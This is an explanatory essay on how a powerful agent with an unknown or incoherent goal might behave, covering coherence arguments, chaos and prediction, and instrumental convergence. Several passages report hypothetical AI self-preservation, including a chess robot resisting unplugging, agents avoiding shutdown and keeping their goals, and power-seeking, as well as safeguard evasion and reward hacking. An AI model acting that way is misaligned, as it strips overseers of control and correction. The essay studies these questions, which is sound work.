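# Would a powerful agent with an arbitrary or incoherent goal behave consistently, erratically or predictably?

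## The question and the three answers to it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on their expected outcomes, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Theorists usually start from the agent's goal and work out what it ought to do. This is harder when a very capable agent has a goal that nobody knows, or has conflicting drives instead of a single goal. AI researchers have argued about how such an agent would behave since at least 2008. Some expect it to become consistent, some expect it to behave erratically, and others expect it to act as if it had one goal that nobody gave it.

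Suppose an AI system runs a large container port better than any human team could. Its developers trained it on thousands of tasks and cannot tell what it is trying to do. It may be trying to keep ships' waiting times short. It may be trying to keep a dashboard figure for waiting times low, which has the same effect until the system finds a way to lower the figure without shortening the waits. Or it may have one set of habits for the cranes and another for the customs queue, with no way to resolve conflicts between them. What should the port's owners expect if they leave it in charge for ten years?

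### Consistency, predictability and chaos

People who ask whether such a system would be "predictable" may mean any of three things. They may mean that its conduct is consistent, so that what it does on Monday and what it does on Friday serve the same end. They may mean that an outsider can foresee its effects, which depends partly on what the outsider knows. Or they may be thinking of the world in which the system acts, which may be chaotic. Chaos in the technical sense is sensitive dependence on starting conditions, which means that two almost identical situations soon develop quite differently, as weather does. This is a property of the system's surroundings, and a system with perfectly steady aims could still have to work in them.

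In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gives an example that helps to separate the three answers. A friend drives a visitor through a strange city to the airport. The visitor can't tell which way the car will turn at any junction, but can tell that it will end up at the airport, even without knowing where the drive began. An astronomer forecasting the positions of the planets, by contrast, has to start from their present positions and run a model forward step by step. Chaos ruins the astronomer's kind of forecast because small errors at the start grow. It does much less harm to the visitor's forecast because a driver who meets a blocked road takes another one.

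A passenger can predict where a driver will end up only if the passenger knows where the driver wants to go and the driver can see trouble in time to correct for it. A perfectly consistent agent may surprise everyone if its goal is unknown. Erratic behaviour can be easy to predict in aggregate. A thousand coin tosses will give roughly five hundred heads, even though coins have no goal.

### Expected utility and the money pump

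The standard model of a consistent agent comes from expected utility theory. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and rates an act by averaging the utilities of the outcomes it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = P(outcome 1) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × U(outcome 2) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The walker scores being dry but encumbered at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If the scores were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank the same, but leaving the umbrella would be worth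 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it.

An expected-utility maximiser scores outcomes with one fixed utility function and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted score. No physical agent does this exactly, because the computation is intractable, as Grace noted in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022).

The usual argument that a capable agent will choose at least roughly as if it scored its options and picked the highest rests on the money pump. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. For example, an agent might prefer an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple, and be willing to pay one cent for any swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a cent to swap the apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for an orange,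 and a third to swap the orange for an apple. It then has an apple again and three cents less, and the trader can start over. No set of scores could produce these choices, because the apple would have to score above the orange, the orange above the pear, and the pear above the apple.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the same example of circular preferences with pizza toppings, then a case where the fault is harder to see. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. In effect, she bought two oranges at four apples each and sold one for two apples and the other for three. Her strategy is "dominated" because another available strategy, doing nothing, would have left her with as many oranges and three more apples.

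The argument gives Alice no reason to like apples more than oranges. There are six ways to rank three fruits strictly from best to worst, and an agent with any of these rankings avoids the money pump. If the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is correct, greater intelligence wouldn't determine the ranking either. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some fuller sense, but he could still be a superb planner.

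Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system, which might have no room for a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay clever for long. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, claiming that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that people able to build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals.

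These claims are about what is possible and do not establish how likely any particular goal is. When theorists know nothing about an agent's goal, they often model it as arbitrary, as if it had been drawn at random from all possible goals. This is a further assumption, because developers do not choose goals at random, even if they cannot say which goal their training has produced.

### Three senses of coherence

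Much of the disagreement about capable agents turns on the word "coherent", which writers use for at least three properties.

An agent has unity of goal when a single fixed goal explains its behaviour well. A thermostat has a high degree of it, since everything it does serves to hold the room at, say, 20 degrees. But a thermostat can still defeat itself. A crude one that controls both a heater and a cooler, with no gap between their switching points, will repeatedly warm the room slightly too far and then cool it slightly too far, and the owner pays for both. An exact expected-utility maximiser would never knowingly choose such waste, so unity of goal rules out self-defeat for that ideal agent, which real devices and people only approximate.

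An agent is free from self-defeat if it does not undo its own work or accept less of everything it wants than it could have. A woman might care about her children, her garden and the cello, and have no common scale on which to weigh them. She never pays for a series of trades that leaves her where she started, and she never wastes a free afternoon, but no single goal explains how she spends her week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility theory lists incommensurable goods like hers among four major challenges to the theory, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

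John Wentworth gives a precise example in *Why Subagents?*. He imagines a pizza buyer run by a committee of two that trades only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a one-topping pizza for one with both, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. No series of trades it accepts leads back to the pizza it started with, so nobody can use it as a money pump. Yet no utility function fits its choices. If one topping scored higher, the committee would trade the other for it, which it refuses to do. If the two scored the same, it would trade pepperoni for mushrooms plus one cent, but the pepperoni member would still refuse.

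The committee can still miss out on free money if it judges one trade at a time. If someone offers to swap its pepperoni for mushrooms and then swap back with a cent added, it turns down the first trade and so never gets the cent. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who defends utility functions concedes that safety from money pumps is not enough to show that an agent has a utility function, and that one must also assume the agent never passes up free money.

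Finally, repeatability means that the same task gives the same result each time it is run. A route planner with a bug may make the driver loop back past the depot every morning before heading for the harbour. Its answer is repeatable, but it is also wrong and self-defeating. A good poker player, by contrast, bluffs at random in order to win, and so plays the same hand differently on different nights.

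*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures repeatability. It splits a model's error into bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next, and defines error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. The buggy route planner would score zero, and so would a schemer that pursued the same wrong goal every time. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accuses the paper of switching between this technical meaning of incoherence and the ordinary English one. The warning is useful because a finding about repeatability does not by itself establish anything about unity of goal.

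### Consistent, erratic, or as if it had a goal

Steve Omohundro made the best-known early case for consistency in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which predicted that goal-seeking systems would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents. In a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) observed that markets and natural selection put pressure only on the irrationalities that some competitor is already exploiting. A machine that can examine and rewrite itself, however, has reason to look for every weakness it might have, and to remove those that wouldn't take too many resources to fix. Conflict between drives is one such weakness, since irrationality in the whole often comes from a clash between parts that are each rational. On this view, the port system would sooner or later notice that the conflict between its crane habits and its customs habits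 was making it lose ships, and would merge them under one goal.

Omohundro's prediction is about the inside of the machine, but Yudkowsky's version requires only that the machine look coherent to us. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is far cleverer than the people watching it, they won't be able to spot the mistakes it still makes, and it may make sense for them to treat it as having one consistent set of preferences. Grace, among others, doubts that an incoherent agent must become consistent by repairing itself piece by piece.

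Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of *Hot Mess*, expects capable agents to be erratic. In 2023 he proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that the more intelligent an entity is, the less well a single goal describes what it does, and he supported it with a small survey of scientists' judgements. Hägele and colleagues also argue that a large language model is by nature a dynamical system, something that moves from state to state, and that only training can turn it into an optimiser that makes steady progress towards a goal. The number of constraints needed to do this often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. However, developers put enormous effort into training, and the argument is weaker against consistency they deliberately produce than against consistency that arises on its own.

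Many drives could also add up to an as-if objective, a goal that describes and predicts behaviour although nothing in the agent represents it. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator, Robert, who finds it taboo to put a price on a life and instead rearranges his budget until he cannot see how to save any more people. If he does this well, his choices will be consistent with a price per life. He might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option above $600,000, without ever thinking of either figure. In the same way, the port system's habits might settle into a pattern that outsiders would sum up as "keep the biggest shipping lines happy", though no developer chose that goal and no part of the system represents it.

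Some research examines how separate drives might combine. In *The coalitional frame*, Richard Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another in their own interests, joined by a further goal of making the whole more systematic. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and ask when merging subagents can leave every one strictly better off by its own measure. Plain averaging of the distributions never achieves this, but a weighted average of their logarithms can, though only if there are at least three possible outcomes.

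*Institutional AI* (2026) also cites some evidence from experiments on AI models. Researchers had language models choose between many pairs of options and fitted a utility function to the choices, which were more coherent in larger models. They also found traces of the utilities in the models' internal states. If that finding holds up, the models represent the objective internally rather than only acting as if they had one.

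An agent's drives need not combine into a single goal, even if the agent wastes nothing. Wentworth's example is a financial market, which is about as hard to exploit as any system we know. In general, a market has no utility function, because what it will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which in turn depends on the market's history. Anyone can invent a goal that fits an agent's past behavior, so treating the agent as if it had that goal is useful only if the goal predicts what the agent does next.

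### Why the answer matters

A capable agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal has reason to get around its safeguards. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that resists being unplugged because it can't win games when it is switched off. Against such an agent, it makes sense to check its goals before handing over control, limit what it can access, and prevent it from controlling its off switch. Hägele and colleagues give a contrasting example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry instead and lets the reactor melt down. This is an industrial accident, and the remedies are closer to those of ordinary engineering, such as backups, alarms, and repeated runs of the same task to make occasional failures stand out, although repetition helps little when an action is irreversible.

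Hägele and colleagues conclude that if erratic failure is the more likely kind, researchers should worry relatively more about badly specified goals and about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in training by means its trainers did not intend. Erratic systems can still be dangerous, and according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein himself finds it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a whole collection of hot messes. Incoherent errors probably have no single cure, since *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes at least three mechanisms behind them, each with its own fix. An as-if objective poses another problem, because developers will not find it in the system's instructions or code and have to infer it from what the system does.

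## Predicting what an agent will achieve without predicting what it will do

The passenger in Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* must know where the driver wants to go, and trust that the driver knows the streets and plans well enough to get there. Whether the driver knows the streets depends on both the driver and the city, but the passenger can rely on that knowledge without knowing any street names.

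A thermostat allows the same kind of forecast, though it has no intelligence. If it is set to 20 degrees, we can predict that the room will be at about 20 degrees tonight without knowing exactly when the heating will come on. The timing is hard to predict because it depends on disturbances such as the weather and how many people walk in, but the heating cancels out their effect on the temperature.

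### A strong chess player and a random one

Yudkowsky also asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can't tell their moves apart and would make the same guess about either player's next move. The belief affects only the weak player's forecast of the result, giving Kasparov a higher probability of winning.

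Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) extends this point with an imaginary chess opponent. Suppose Yudkowsky, who plays about two games a year, assigns a probability to every move Kasparov might make in each position, and that these probabilities are well calibrated, so that moves he rates at 10 per cent are played about one time in ten. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky is as unsure what the computer will do as he would be facing Kasparov, yet he would expect to beat the computer easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

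The computer plays even worse than Yudkowsky, because he would choose the best move he could see and the computer often picks another. It occasionally makes a terrible move that he gave a small probability only because he couldn't rule it out. Kasparov also makes moves that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, but he makes them because they are better than Yudkowsky realised. A surprising move is therefore a bad sign for the opponent if Kasparov makes it, but a good sign if the computer does.

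A perfect reasoner could not make identical forecasts for each move by two opponents and opposite forecasts for who will win, because multiplying the probabilities through every possible game would give the same chance of winning against either opponent. Humans can hold both forecasts because they can't do that calculation. Their belief that Kasparov will win is extra knowledge that their guesses about single moves leave out.

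Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how observers become less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of the final outcome as the agent becomes more capable. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. The effect can disappear in very simple, closed settings such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves and a superhuman player could not improve on them.

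### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

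The proof shows only that an observer cannot foresee every decision by thought alone. Many individual decisions may still be predictable. Even a weak player can say that Kasparov will not walk into an obvious checkmate. Someone with a copy of a program can also find out its answer by running it on the same inputs, which takes no cleverness. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win.

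His remark about routes matters more for anyone affected by the system. There are endless ways to reach any goal, and he thinks people would find most of them unacceptable. A passenger who is sure of reaching the airport can't be equally sure that the driver will stop at red lights. If the owners of the container port knew that their AI system's goal was short waiting times, they could reasonably forecast short waits, but not whether the system would achieve them by turning small ships away.

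### When nobody knows the goal

A passenger who doesn't know the destination can predict little more than that the car will end up somewhere the driver wants to be, which could be anywhere in the city.

We can still know something about the means an agent will use. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine with well-made pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that its builders were intelligent and needed to move energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Energy would be useful even to many agents with randomly chosen goals.

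An observer can also try to infer an agent's goal from its record. Arbital suggests that if the past effects of an agent's actions have a short description, that description may be its goal, and the observer can expect similar effects in future. After five years of short queues, the port's owners might infer that the system wants short queues. But the same record would fit a system that cares only about the dashboard figure, and the owners might discover that they guessed wrong only after relying on the guess.

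Surprising actions are also hard to interpret when the agent's goal is unknown. If the port system sends half its cranes to an empty quay, the owners can't tell whether the move serves its goal, as Kasparov's surprising moves do, or is arbitrary, like the random computer's. In chess they could wait to see who wins, but here they don't know what outcome would count as success for the system. They could rerun the situation in a simulator to see whether the choice varies, but a choice that never varies could still be a mistake.

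### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Predicting the outcome also assumes that the agent can bring about what it wants. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in a series of pages that chaos limits what an agent can bring about, however intelligent it is.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified pinball table with three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

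Imagine two balls travelling side by side on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference between those directions is an angle of at least d/R. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, which doubles the difference, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least 2L/R times d. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, and the rule for N bounces is:

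distance after N bounces ≥ 5^N × distance at the start

Twelve bounces multiply the starting error by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

Better equipment helps only a little. A starting error of a tenth of a millimetre outgrows the disk's radius at the fourth bounce, and an error a million times smaller does so at the twelfth. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit that quantum mechanics sets on precision. This is probably too strict, since the uncertainty principle would allow something as heavy as a steel ball to be placed much more precisely. Prediction would then reach its limit nearer twenty bounces. The argument still holds, because every further bounce requires five times the precision.

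Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that performance on some tasks has a low limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. Their standard example is the weather. They write that beyond about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages for the same place. A superintelligence could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, but not of those whose statistics also change chaotically.

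AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses chaos theory to criticize a story told among people who worry about AI. In the story, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a long chain of consequences ends in factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of plan ridiculous because the chain will include a chaotic system that nobody can predict. It also doubts that a superintelligence could learn to manipulate people by testing messages on simulated copies of them, because where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second.

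It can be hard to establish exactly how high such a ceiling is. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until a machine-learning weather model best matched what had happened next. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method used later weather data. The same starting conditions reduced the error in a second model by at most 21 per cent, which suggests that much of the gain came from correcting the first model's faults. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that four recent AI weather models did not reproduce well the fast early growth of very small errors, which limits real forecasts.

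### Does long-range planning reward intelligence?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply the same idea to power. They argue that forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, until they are no better than a rule of thumb and extra intelligence doesn't help. They expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because people can judge a bridge design on its merits but can judge a ten-year strategy only by carrying it out. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

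Their evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and lawyers and judges about 0.9. Members of parliament scored about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6, although Barak and Edelman say these jobs have longer horizons. But the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, almost the same as the lawyers and judges. Scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 for the heads of the smallest firms. This fits their argument poorly, because Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as long-horizon decisions.

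AI Impacts is not convinced either, though it might have been expected to agree with them. The Swedish figures would make sense if companies also want charismatic leaders and have to accept less intelligence to get them. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world is itself difficult. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of each further gain in intelligence, but thinks humans with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete effectively with a superintelligence.

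### Steering instead of forecasting

The pinball calculation assumes the player can't touch the ball after launching it. Suppose instead that the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, and had to keep it within a centimetre of a chosen path. If errors grow fivefold between nudges, each nudge has to bring the ball back to within two millimetres of the path. That precision is enough for any number of bounces. Without the nudges, the starting error would have to be less than half the width of an atom for the ball to stay within a centimetre of the path for twelve bounces.

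Professional players use an even simpler strategy. Heninger reports that they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the table. His calculation limits how long anyone can keep a ball bouncing among three disks, but not how high a player can score. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made the general point that intelligence acts on the world as well as predicting it.

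A simulated fluid shows this more clearly. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) studied a chaotic flow that occasionally produces violent bursts. In a simplified two-dimensional picture of the flow, the calm states form a ring around the states where bursts happen. A simple controller pushed the flow back whenever it strayed from a circle that lay among the calm states. The flow still wandered a long way around the circle, but it produced no bursts in the run tested, and the controller added or removed very little energy. An observer could have predicted that there would be no burst without knowing where on the circle the flow would be.

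Feedback can make long-range forecasts less valuable in economic decisions too. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models someone who has to keep adapting to a changing world, receives new forecasts in every period, and pays more for sudden changes than for gradual ones. In this model, short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The exception is a decision that can't be revised. The American Economic Association's summary of the research gives the example of farmers who have to choose their crops at the start of the season and can't change them when the weather turns.

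Barak and Edelman's argument is weaker against an agent that can revise its plans as it goes. A chief executive with a ten-year aim does not need a ten-year forecast if the company can change course every month. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also apply to humans, who plainly do manage to plan in a chaotic world. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence would do little better than humans would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth using.

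However, according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), feedback works only if the controller can apply the same sort of influence as the disturbances it is correcting, and can do so before the errors grow too large. For complete control of a human brain, this could mean precise microscopic inputs inside the skull more than once a second. That seems a good reason to doubt that anyone could steer a person's every thought, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could talk someone into signing a contract, since it could watch how the person reacted and try again.

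Weather control shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be. In theory, a small, well-timed push to the chaotic atmosphere might divert a cyclone. But according to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), no known published study had applied the most promising method, which uses sets of forecasts to find the right push, to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) proposes the modest aim of temporarily stopping errors from growing.

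Chaos therefore limits which outcomes an agent can reach but does not affect which ones it seeks. The port system might want clear skies on a particular day next spring as steadily as it wants short queues. It can keep queues short by moving cranes whenever a ship is late, but it cannot control the weather, so an outsider who knew both goals should be more confident that it will achieve the short queues.

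Even an outsider who knew little about an agent could guess that it will make its surroundings less chaotic. AI Impacts suggests that anything that makes plans will tend to do this, because plans work better in predictable surroundings. City planners, for example, try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, and engineers usually try to minimise turbulence. But people sometimes create chaos on purpose, as when they make dice or stir lemonade to mix in the sugar.

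## Choices to expect when the goal is drawn at random

Predictable surroundings are one of several things that might help an agent whatever it wants. Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, acquire resources and improve themselves. He called these tendencies "drives", a word that *Instrumental succession* says did not imply any conscious wish. Bostrom turned the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. In his example, an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats, possibly including people.

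Bostrom claims that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. The philosopher Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He therefore tests Bostrom's conclusion directly, by asking what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random.

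### How to draw a desire at random

Gallow starts with a list of possible worlds, which are all the ways things might turn out as far as the agent knows. A desire function scores each world by how well it satisfies the agent. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, as the walker with the umbrella did, but an outsider no longer knows the scores. Gallow therefore uses a probability distribution over all possible desire functions that meets three conditions. Every world has the same expected score. Each world's score is as likely to be a given amount above that expected score as the same amount below it. The scores are also independent, so learning how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

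The test is whether an agent with n acts to choose from picks a particular act more often than one time in n. This is a low bar. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

If the agent makes a single choice between two acts, neither act passes the test, however elaborate they are. Every desire function has a mirror image, which puts each world as far below the average as the original puts it above. The mirror image is exactly as likely as the original, and it reverses the agent's preference. So the agent is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

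This result depends on allowing the agent to care about anything, including what it does along the way. An agent that calculates pi might dislike pausing to turn people into computers, and Gallow thinks we can't rule that out if we claim to know nothing about its desires. Many earlier formal studies described the worlds more coarsely, leaving out which act the agent had chosen. In a coarse model, some acts can never be the only best one. For instance, if the agent can bring about any world for certain, a lottery over those worlds can never be better than all of its other options.

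### Keeping options open and avoiding lotteries

Biases appear once the agent has three outcomes to compare. Suppose the port system can sign a ten-year contract with shipping line A today, or wait until tomorrow and then choose between lines B and C. Suppose also that each contract leads to one certain world, and that the three worlds' scores are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each world is then equally likely to have the highest score. The system signs today only if A's world scores highest, so it waits two times in three.

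This is consistent with the 50-50 rule, which still holds between any two of the contracts. The agent is more likely to wait because waiting covers two complete plans, one that ends with B and one that ends with C. Gallow finds the same bias whether the agent settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, or decides today based on a prediction of what it will choose tomorrow. The bias can be very large. In Gallow's own example, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With thirty prizes, it takes the first one only one time in thirty.

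The same arithmetic applies to goal preservation. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between outcomes a and b, or adopt new desires that will certainly make it choose a. It compares three possibilities: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the scores for all three possibilities come from the same distribution, the probability is again two in three.

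Gallow also finds a bias against leaving things to chance. Suppose the port system can sign with A, sign with B, or toss a fair coin that gives the contract to C or D. The coin toss scores the average of two worlds. An average of two independent numbers varies less than either number does, so the coin toss seldom scores very badly or very well. But the system chooses whichever act scores highest, so an act gains nothing from seldom scoring badly. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the coin toss comes out best with this probability, where the arcsine is in radians:

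1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / 2π ≈ 0.304

That is about 30 per cent, rather than 33, and the system signs with A about 35 per cent of the time and with B equally often.

Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A certain outcome gets 1 and the fair coin gets about 0.71. He proves that when scores are normally distributed, the agent is more likely to choose an act the higher this number is, as happens here.

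He also proves that in a single decision among n acts, every act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is one in four for three acts. A lottery over a huge number of worlds would come close to this minimum. Its score would nearly always be close to the average, so it would be chosen only when A and B both scored below average, which happens one time in four. With ten acts the minimum is 1 in 512, so an act that leaves a lot to chance could be chosen very rarely over nine acts with certain outcomes. However, all real acts have uncertain outcomes, and the size of the bias depends on how much the acts differ.

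### Survival, resources and the rest of Bostrom's list

Bostrom's convergent means are self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Gallow finds a bias towards goal preservation, at least in many simple decisions, but not towards any of the others. An agent that makes itself cleverer can't foresee what it will choose afterwards, so enhancement may leave more to chance. Stopping to acquire resources would only delay an agent whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

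A bias towards keeping options open can also lead an agent to risk its life. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. The safe option leads to no further choices and roulette may lead to many, so an agent with random desires will probably play roulette. A random desire function is as likely to put a world in which the agent dies above the average as below it, so we can't assume that the agent wants to live.

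It is also unclear whether these biases would make an agent more likely to wipe out humanity. People might threaten the agent's existence and so reduce its later choices. But people also force decisions on one another, and an agent alone in the world might have fewer choices to make. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

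How weak the support is depends on which decisions such an agent will face, and Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to those decisions because he knows of no natural way to do it. An agent whose owners want to switch it off may face a choice more like the game with thirty prizes, where the odds favoured waiting by 29 to 1, than like Russian roulette.

### When similar worlds have similar scores

Independence is the least realistic of Gallow's conditions. For example, an agent that wants short queues will like any two worlds with short queues about equally, however else they differ.

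Suppose shipping lines B and C are sister companies with the same ships and the same prices, so that a system that likes one contract will probably like the other. Let r be the correlation between their scores, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they are always equal. If A's score stays independent and all three are normally distributed, the chance that the system waits is:

3/4 − arcsin((1 + r) / 2) / 2π

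| Correlation between B and C | Chance of waiting |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 52% |
| 1 | 50% |

When the correlation is 1, B and C are the same option, so the system is again choosing between two options.

Similarity doesn't always weaken the bias, though. If all three worlds resemble one another to the same degree, each is still equally likely to be the best, and the system still waits two times in three. If A resembles B while C is different, the chance of waiting rises towards three in four, because C is the best about half the time and A and B, which score almost the same, are each the best about a quarter of the time. Similarity can make goal preservation more likely in the same way, when an agent cares a lot about getting outcome a and hardly at all about what it will desire later. Such an agent gives nearly the same score to getting a with its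 old desires and getting a with new ones.

In an online discussion, Gallow replied to a critic that if this is the wrong way to spread probability over desires, he would like to hear the right one. That seems a fair challenge to defenders of instrumental convergence, who also need a way of counting goals if they say that "most goals" favour survival. The obvious candidate is the range of goals that real training methods produce, but we can't work out that range from decision theory.

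### Shuffling the rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues found a way to count goals without deciding how likely each one is. Thorstad (2026) simplifies their theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each act.

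Suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. The rewards for these three outcomes are 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of these and a corner gets it in the other four, so entering the room is the better choice in two-thirds of cases, the same fraction as before.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best in an order, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the left-hand corner gives an order in which the room is best. Two different orders never turn into the same one, so at least as many orders favour the room as favour shutdown.

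The general theorem applies when the possibilities one act opens up include a relabelled copy of all those another act opens up. If no other act leads to the same states, at least as many shuffled reward functions favour the act with more possibilities as favour the other. This holds however much the agent discounts the future, and whatever the observer believed about its rewards before the shuffling.

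Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. On this definition, states with more options tend to have more power. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so they conclude that agents will tend to avoid it. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

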